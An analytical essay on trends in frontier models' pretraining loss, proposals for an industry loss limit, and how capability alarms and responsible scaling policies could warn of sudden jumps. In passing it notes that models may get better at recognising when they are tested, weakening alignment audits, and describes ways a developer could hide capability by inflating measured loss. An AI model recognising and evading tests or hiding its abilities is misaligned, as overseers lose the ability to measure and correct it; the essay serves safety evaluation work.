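$$L(t) = L_b - 0.022\,(t-t_b) - 0.134\,\max(0,\;t-t_b)$$

where *t* is the release date in years, *t<sub>b</sub>* is the date of the bend and *L<sub>b</sub>* is the loss at that date. The last term is zero until the bend, which the fit places in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

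A fit like this estimates two slopes, a date and a level from about a dozen points, and its steep part covers less than ten months of releases. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, but according to thezvi that model's loss is lower still, so it isn't evidence that the fall has stopped.

Most of the fall in the slow part, before the bend, came in one step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a long flat stretch followed. The fitted slope of 0.022 a year gives a total fall of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 over the three or four years from GPT-3.5 to the bend, and that one step was already 0.08. The fitted line averages the step and the flat stretch, so it makes the decline look steadier than it was.

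How fast loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 depends on the date used for GPT-3.5. If that date is ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, loss fell by 0.08 in less than four months, by GPT-4's release in March 2023. That is faster than in 2026. If GPT-3.5 was a year older than GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 in a year, about half the 2026 rate. Either way, the recent decline looks less exceptional when compared with this earlier drop than with the average for 2022 to 2025.

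OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. It also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

A critic of METR's analysis who writes as gw (2026) gives a more detailed version of the first explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It then fixed the problem and, around March 2026, applied the accumulated research to a model codenamed Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had unused computing power, so it could train several larger models in quick succession.

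The timing fits this account, since Gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for a large training run of three or four months. Gw doesn't claim to have proved the account, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline for judging other explanations.

Whether the fast rate will last depends on its cause. A backlog can be used only once, while research automated by ever better models could keep the loss falling quickly. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the loss has fallen by an average of a little over 0.04 a year since GPT-4. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's next window at three rates.

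| Assumed rate | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (METR's slow line) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.043 a year (average since GPT-4) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.156 a year (METR's fast line) | 5 months | 6 months |

METR's post also discusses what further data would help. The machine learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That plot would separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, which a plot against dates combines. In an invented example, if the irreducible loss were 0.50 and the exponent of the scaling law were 0.1, going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.75 with unchanged methods would take about 100 times the compute. If OpenAI had used only ten times as much, better methods would have supplied the equivalent of another factor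 of ten.

Even that plot could not show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

### Could the measurement have produced the shape?

A change of tokenizer may partly explain the flat stretch. According to thezvi, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, GPT-4o used o200k, and some readers worry that the chart doesn't correct for the switch. The names refer to vocabularies of about 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token.

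If the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 nats on each, its total loss is 910 nats. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 0.96 per token. It would look worse by 0.05 on the chart, more than half the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A correction of that size, spread over three years, would add roughly 0.016 a year to the early decline. The later decline would then be about four times as fast as the early one, instead of seven times.

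But the switch to o200k came in 2024, so it cannot explain a drop that began in 2026. It could make the bend look sharper than it was, but only a later change of tokenizer or test could have created the bend.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

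A small sample alone probably can't explain the bend. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.005, and the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is thirty times that. The real error would be larger because neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent. But every model is tested on the same code, and a stretch that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so the differences between models are more reliable than the individual losses.

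A bias towards newer models is harder to rule out. OpenAI's codebase has its own coding style and uses particular libraries. A model trained on more recent public code might predict that codebase better because it has seen more of those libraries, without being much better at predicting other text. A larger sample of the same code would not remove this advantage, but measuring the same models on several kinds of text might. Earlier experiments with C4 and RedPajama showed how much the choice of text can matter.

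*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, provides independent support for the flat stretch. It describes very little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining compute, but OpenAI quietly retired it and concentrated on reinforcement learning. Gw gives a similar account. If OpenAI wasn't scaling up pretraining, its loss would probably change little, whatever the tokenizer.

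### Did lower loss bring the new abilities?

Thezvi accepts that mathematical ability jumped in the model with a loss of 0.76, but not that the lower loss caused the jump. Between 2022 and 2026 OpenAI also improved its post-training and taught its models to reason at length. Any two things that improve over the same years will be correlated, so a chart of one company's successive models can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effects of these other changes.

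Comparing models from different dates with similar losses is a better guide. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, so OpenAI's progress in between must have come almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki accepts that loss does not reflect such gains. The levels in his table therefore reflect both the base models and what OpenAI knew how to do with them at the time.

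The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, rose while OpenAI's loss was still on the flat part of its curve. The research organisation Epoch AI, which compiles the index, gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1 in December. The index rose at about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August to GPT-5.2 Pro, and at about the same rate from then to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, although METR's bend falls in February.

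Three months is too short to rule out an acceleration, and the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro overlap. Post-training may also need time to make use of a better base model. But these early scores show no sign of anything like a sevenfold increase.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, that the index's frontier score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's models were responsible for that change, so their abilities accelerated while their loss was flat. Their loss accelerated more than a year later.

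For Anthropic, Nostalgebraist finds no acceleration in ECI scores in 2024, but a similar doubling of their rate of increase in late 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes a separate METR report, according to which Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research and development. OpenAI gives automation a much smaller role, though it is explaining the loss of its own models rather than the task performance of Anthropic's.

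Nostalgebraist asks why anyone should prefer METR's explanation to the simpler one that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling in 2024 to AI assistance, because the coding agents of the time weren't good enough. Each company seems to have sped up once, but if AI-assisted research were driving progress across the industry, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time.

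Pretraining loss can help distinguish the two explanations because it excludes the effects of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, the company's ECI score could start rising faster while its loss continued on its earlier trend. AI assistance with all kinds of research would be more likely to speed up improvement in both. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed it alongside the company's ECI trend. Loss falls over time at both companies, which is consistent with either explanation, so the argument depends on when each curve bends and by how much.

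### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft provided the first direct comparison with OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's code, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used the data with OpenAI's permission, and its model has the same tokenizer, so the two losses are on the same scale.

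This makes it possible to test Pachocki's view that loss largely determines a base model's latent abilities. If he is right, MAI-2 should come close to GPT-5.6 Sol when both receive the same post-training. If it falls well short, equal loss on OpenAI's code does not imply similar latent abilities. However, OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's own code, in which case MAI-2 could predict other text better than GPT-5.6 Sol despite the equal loss.

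Most companies use different tokenizers, so Suleyman expects them to need bits per byte. The conversion is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

where *L* is the loss per token in nats. Dividing by ln 2, or 0.693, turns nats into bits, and the second factor removes the effect of token length.

A model with a loss of 0.819 per token and an average of 4 bytes per token needs 0.295 bits per byte. A hypothetical competitor with a loss of 0.860 and an average of 4.4 bytes per token needs 0.282 bits per byte, so it is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token.

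Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such differences change the relation between loss on general text and loss on test answers, so two companies' models could have the same bits per byte and still differ in ability.

A shared test would need text that no company has trained on and that favours none of them. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case and says the industry will need other datasets. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could make such a test fairly easily. In their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published on 2 December 2026, they are more worried about other problems.

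Some evidence suggests that the choice of text used to measure loss is not decisive. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with public parameters and got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. He studied how abilities change over time at a given loss, so the result doesn't show that two particular companies' models would rank in the same order on every text.

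Thezvi argues that comparing companies can wait, because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low loss doesn't prove accuracy. If a common misconception appears in the held-out text, a model can lower its loss by predicting it.

### Agreeing on a loss not to cross

Pachocki wants developers to set a first common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and to state what would allow them to go beyond it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning. He expects current alignment auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, partly because models will get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. He also wants shared rules for evaluating new models and for having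 critics try to break the safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to use) by the time a developer first uses the model.

Loss has a practical advantage as a limit because, before a large training run, a company can use its scaling law to estimate whether the model will cross the agreed limit. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

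A limit on loss also adjusts for better methods, which a limit on compute does not. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs and a company then makes its methods three times as efficient. The company can now train a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs without breaking the agreement. Under a limit on loss, it would have to stop at the same loss as before, but would use a third of the compute to reach it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this argument for OpenAI's approach, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

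Pachocki names four difficulties with using loss to measure progress. Losses are hard to compare across companies, and they don't correspond to any task people care about. They also don't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could reach, for OpenAI's code.

The last of these makes it hard to know how much a given limit would hold companies back. Assume again that the scaling exponent is 0.1, and that companies want to reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70. This removes 23% of the avoidable loss and takes about 14 times the compute if the floor is 0.50, but removes 55% and takes about 2,700 times the compute if the floor is 0.65. Companies might therefore reach a limit of 0.70 with one large training run, or it might be far out of reach with current methods.

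Larsen and colleagues reply that the unknown floor and the distance from real tasks matter mainly for deciding when to apply a limit. They think one should apply now, because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. They analyse a simple limit under which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and conclude that it would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

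Freezing each company at its own best loss would avoid the need to compare losses between companies. It would also keep companies behind OpenAI from catching up, which gives them a reason to refuse. A common limit would let them catch up, but it requires a common scale for loss.

Companies could also game the measure by inflating a model's loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it assigns a probability of zero to a token in the test, its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. A subtler version might assign a probability of one in a million to 1% of the test's tokens, when the model would otherwise have given each of them 50%. That adds about 0.13 to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.69, inside OpenAI's next window, would appear to have a loss of 0.82.

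Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors could catch such tricks by reading the pretraining code and datasets, and perhaps by training the model briefly to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Some cases would be difficult even for honest companies. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing ones, and that could raise its loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

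Another drawback is what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods that the limit prevents their company from using. If these discoveries halved the compute needed for a given loss every eight months, a two-year limit would leave companies with an unused eightfold gain in efficiency. They could use it all at once when the limit ended, or someone could steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that delay is still worthwhile if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from faster progress later.

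Progress outside pretraining may be the greatest weakness of relying on pretraining loss. Ivanov estimated that when the base model's loss stays the same, the ECI scores of open reasoning models still rise at 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gains 10 points a year, models with a fixed loss gain about 5, so a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

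Ivanov warns that this may not carry over to the leading closed models. OpenAI's history suggests that preventing improvements in loss would have an even smaller effect, since its ECI scores rose quickly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while its loss barely changed. Freezing pretraining would also free up money and researchers for post-training. But the easiest gains from post-training may already have been made, and future gains may depend on better base models.

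Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. Kaplan most wants to avoid a similar outcome, recursive self-improvement in which AI systems design their successors without human oversight or control. He welcomed OpenAI's data and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he emphasises that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and he thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

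Agreement may be difficult for legal and commercial reasons too. In November, thezvi thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing its training losses until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market flotation was due to end. Kaplan's article came out ten days before that date. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals, especially developers of open-weight models, would accept a shared limit. Pachocki's proposal doesn't set a first limit or a date, or name anyone to judge whether companies comply.

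## How would an alarm built on the gap work?

An alarm built on the gap compares a model's task scores with the scores evaluators expected from its pretraining loss. Its main weakness is that it can go off only after a score has jumped. An agreed limit on pretraining loss would apply regardless of the model's task scores.

### The timing problem

The usefulness of a warning depends on its lead time:

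$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Suppose a model becomes able to exploit software flaws on 10 April, partway through training, and evaluators first test it on 1 June. The lead time is −52 days. Testing a checkpoint every week would cut the delay to a few days, but the lead time still could not be positive. If the company plans to release the model on 1 July, the alarm comes 30 days before the public gets access. That is early enough to inform the release decision, but too late for anyone who needed to prepare before the company had such a model.

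Studies of other alarms show that a high detection rate doesn't guarantee early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that use a model's internal activity to detect responses that degenerate into loops. On a Mistral model, they caught 99% of the failures, but more than half of the time they gave no warning before the loop began. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked models that were becoming misaligned during finetuning. In the 24 runs where both the model and the monitor crossed the danger level, the alarm came before the model crossed it in 4 runs, at the same step in 16 and afterward in 4.

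Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much warning a loss-based alarm gave before each of 30 small transformers, differing only in their seed, learned to copy repeated sequences. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they learned to do this, but it typically fired only 50 steps beforehand, when the change was already under way. Howe calls this "a nowcast, not a forecast". A progress measure based on an attention head that forms earlier ranked the runs equally well and gave 975 steps of warning, about 15% of the run.

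Howe also tested for false alarms with 15 runs in which the ability was blocked, either because the data contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But in a second artificial language, where the early attention head was useful for something else, the head formed in all ten blocked runs and caused ten false alarms. These disappeared when the alarm also required some early signs of copying. The results cover one ability in tiny models, and Howe knew beforehand which internal change to look for. A developer with a single large training run has no copies of that run to calibrate the alarm against and no blocked runs for counting false alarms.

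An alarm based on the gap can still give advance warning of jumps on other tasks, if a jump on one task makes jumps on others more likely. Liu and colleagues' models learned 91 simple tasks in a similar order, which gives this idea some support, at least for tasks that earlier models have already learned.

### From forecast to alarm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Using earlier models, fit a curve from loss to score for each task, and estimate how far ordinary scores stray from it.
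2. Measure the new model's loss and write down a forecast and an interval for each task before testing.
3. Test the model with the same questions, prompts and scoring rule as before.
4. Subtract the forecast from the score and compare the difference with the usual error.
5. Apply a rule chosen in advance, and carry out the response that goes with it.

The fourth step amounts to calculating

$$z = \frac{y-\hat{y}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{s_f^2 + s_r^2}$$

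where *y* is the score and *ŷ* the forecast. The usual error *s* combines the forecast's own error, *s<sub>f</sub>*, with the chance variation in the new model's score, *s<sub>r</sub>*. Suppose the forecast is 42%, *s<sub>f</sub>* is 4 points and *s<sub>r</sub>* is 3, so *s* is 5. If errors follow a normal distribution, an interval meant to contain 90% of ordinary scores runs from about 34% to 50%. A score of 67% is 25 points above the forecast, or five times the usual error, and sets off the alarm.

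Now suppose evaluators test 40 tasks and the model has made a large jump on one. About two of the other 39 scores (5%) will be above their intervals by chance, so the evaluators can expect three alarms, of which one is real. If only one model in ten has a jump, they will see about 20 false alarms for every real one. A stricter limit reduces the false alarms but misses more of the small jumps.

| Ordinary scores above the limit | Limit above the forecast | False alarms among 39 tasks | Chance of catching a 10-point jump | Chance of catching a 25-point jump |
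|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 points | 2 | 64% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 12 points | 0.4 | 37% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 15 points | 0.04 | 14% | 97% |

The strict limit misses almost no large jumps. Evaluators who also care about small jumps could keep the loose limit and retest every task that exceeds it with new questions. Retesting removes alarms caused by lucky answers, but a mistaken forecast will produce the same gap again.

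The example assumes that all 40 tasks have a usable forecast. Only 39% of the tasks in Lourie and colleagues' sample followed a simple curve, so many real tasks would need wider intervals or a different method. The forecast errors may also share a cause. If the errors were independent, fewer than one model in a thousand would set off eight or more false alarms across the 40 tasks. Eight alarms at once therefore suggest either a broad improvement or a mistake in the loss measurement that all the forecasts depend on.

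### Partial credit and repeated runs

Using a continuous metric can keep an alarm from going off. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and a new model is forecast to get 96% of them right, which gives it a 29% chance of completing the task. The model gets 98% of steps right and completes the task 55% of the time. Its all-or-nothing score is 26 points above the forecast. Its per-step score is only 2 points above, or about 0.02 nats of loss per step, which could easily be within the forecast's interval.

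But the model now completes the task almost twice as often as expected, and an evaluator who looked only at partial credit would miss this. Using both scores is safer. If only the all-or-nothing score is out of range, small gains on each step have probably multiplied, and the evaluator can correct the forecast for the next model. If both are out of range, the model has improved in a way the loss did not predict.

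Repeated training with different seeds makes the forecast more precise. Suppose that with one small model at each size the forecast's error is 8 points, all of it due to differences between seeds, and that the large model's score varies by 3 points. The gap must then reach about 14 points to trigger the alarm. Averaging four runs at each size halves the forecast's error and lowers that threshold to about 8 points. Further runs help less and less, because the developer will train the large model only once and its 3 points of variation remain.

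When runs split into successes and failures, evaluators need to forecast the chance of success instead of an average score. If 6 of 20 small runs score about 90% and the rest score about 5%, a larger model that scores 90% should not surprise them much.

### What different gaps can mean

When a new model's loss is on trend but a score is far above its forecast, the model may have just crossed a loss threshold for that task. Alternatively, test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the run may have been lucky. Evaluators can rescore the answers with partial credit, then write new questions of the same kind. Suppose the forecast was 42% and the model scores 67% on the published test. If it scores 44% on the new questions, leaked questions probably explain the gap. If it scores 65%, the ability is probably real, and related tasks are worth testing next.

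Loss can also fall faster than its trend while scores stay flat. This may happen because the new training data resembles the held-out text more closely, or because a new tokenizer lowered the loss per token. To check for both, evaluators can measure bits per byte on several unrelated kinds of text. If the faster fall appears on all of them, the model has probably become better at prediction, and the tests may be too hard or too easy to show it. This pattern is the most likely to give early warning, since loss improves before any jump in the scores. A sensible response would be to test more often, add harder tasks and track the loss on correct answers.

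If scores rise while loss stays flat, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the usual causes are post-training, longer reasoning and tools. Evaluators can separate their effects from those of pretraining by giving an older base model the new post-training and the same tools. If the old model scored 40%, the new one scores 65%, and the old base model scores 62% with these additions, then pretraining contributed about 3 of the 25 points.

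Such an improvement may come from outside the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how someone could discover a better way to draw out a model's abilities that needs only ordinary paid access. Users of a model already on sale could then suddenly gain abilities that had never gone through safety testing. Evaluators would miss this if they ran the alarm only when a new base model was ready.

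### Abilities nobody tests for

No rule can detect a jump on a task that is missing from the tests. If evaluators have 40 tasks and the model gains an ability that none of them tests, all 40 scores may match their forecasts. Adding tasks reduces the problem but also produces more false alarms, and evaluators can only write tests for abilities they have thought of.

Shah and colleagues rely partly on users to find abilities that the developer missed. They recommend releasing models in stages, because a large number of users will probably discover these abilities. Their discoveries help developers prepare for the next model, but the people who discover a dangerous ability already have access to it. The approach also works less well for a model that only the company's own staff use.

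### How far a jump is likely to spread

Shah and colleagues argue that sudden improvements across many tasks at once are rare. Their safety plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. This lets them prepare for the next few steps in scale instead of for arbitrarily powerful systems.

They support this partly with the history of technology. When many researchers work on separate parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues found several technologies that had made more than a century's usual progress at once, but Grace concluded that such leaps are rare enough to make one in AI fairly unlikely.

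The evidence from language models is more direct. Gadre and colleagues predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the target model's compute. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight standard benchmarks, and that the main factor rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute. Owen's study supports continuity less strongly. Its forecasts of overall BIG-bench and MMLU scores were off by up to 20 points after a tenfold increase in compute, which is too imprecise for a sensitive alarm.

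On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90% in one step. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a test that its designers chose because models did badly on it. Each of these jumps involved roughly ten times as much compute or more. Most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points.

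They can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model that suddenly becomes good at one part of a cyberattack may still fail at the rest. They also expect the most serious harms to require reliable performance over complex plans. This expectation is less reassuring when someone can easily make many attempts and check the results. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

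The paper acknowledges other limits. Researchers may have chosen the continuous metrics that smooth out a jump only after seeing the jump. Most studies of emergence vary model size but keep prompts and tools fixed, so they may miss jumps caused by better ways of using a model. A radically new training technique could also break the trend, though the team thinks this unlikely.

If Shah and colleagues are right, a single alarm is weak evidence that other abilities have jumped, and evaluators should first check tasks that depend on the same skill. Simultaneous alarms on several unrelated tasks would be more worrying, because they would contradict the assumption behind the safety plan.

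The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also describes overall performance as improving steadily, but emphasizes the surprises more. It warns that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably, which makes planning difficult. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In its example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have predicted that improvement.

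### When to run the tests

Progress that is smooth relative to computing power and research effort may not be smooth over time. If AI systems speed up research, a model could improve as much in three months as earlier ones did in a year, and tests on fixed dates would be too far apart. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, once addressed this by tying tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, doubling both the compute and the efficiency of training multiplies effective compute by four.

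In 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to monitor finetuning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post critical of a later version, quotes this original rule. The fourfold rule covers improvements from pretraining, and the three-month rule covers those that leave pretraining loss unchanged. In the invented scaling law used earlier, with an exponent of 0.1, a fourfold increase in compute removes 13% of the avoidable loss. A developer could therefore schedule tests by loss without knowing which ability will appear at which value.

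The early policy also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model is that far from a dangerous level when it passes a test, then at the next test, after a fourfold increase, it would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level. But the margin helps only if evaluators can tell how far away the dangerous level is. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in one area its tests were not designed to establish the margin and its techniques could not predict it with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

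In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in version 2. It kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three-month interval, which had led to rushed tests, with six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The forum post objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy contains no interval based on effective compute. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

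The policy gives an example of progress that lets us compare the two approaches. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, effective compute rises ninefold, or 81-fold at twice that rate of progress.

| Rise in effective compute per year | Time for a fourfold rise | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

At the slower rate, a six-monthly report comes sooner than the old rule would have required a test. At the faster rate, effective compute could rise ninefold between reports, and only the separate analyses would cover the months in between. Those analyses depend on Anthropic noticing that a model is significantly more capable, which an alarm is supposed to help it do.

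Version 3.4 includes a different kind of alarm, based on the pace of progress. Anthropic will consider AI research dramatically accelerated if overall abilities improve, or seem about to improve, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. This alarm could detect a broad acceleration, but a jump in one dangerous ability would hardly change the overall rate. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

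An alarm also needs a response that the company is willing to carry out. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that the company saw a perverse incentive in its old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Version 3 removed the general commitment to pause and relies more on publishing risks and safety goals. The company still promises to delay highly capable models in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Williams and Freund think the published reports add useful transparency but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.
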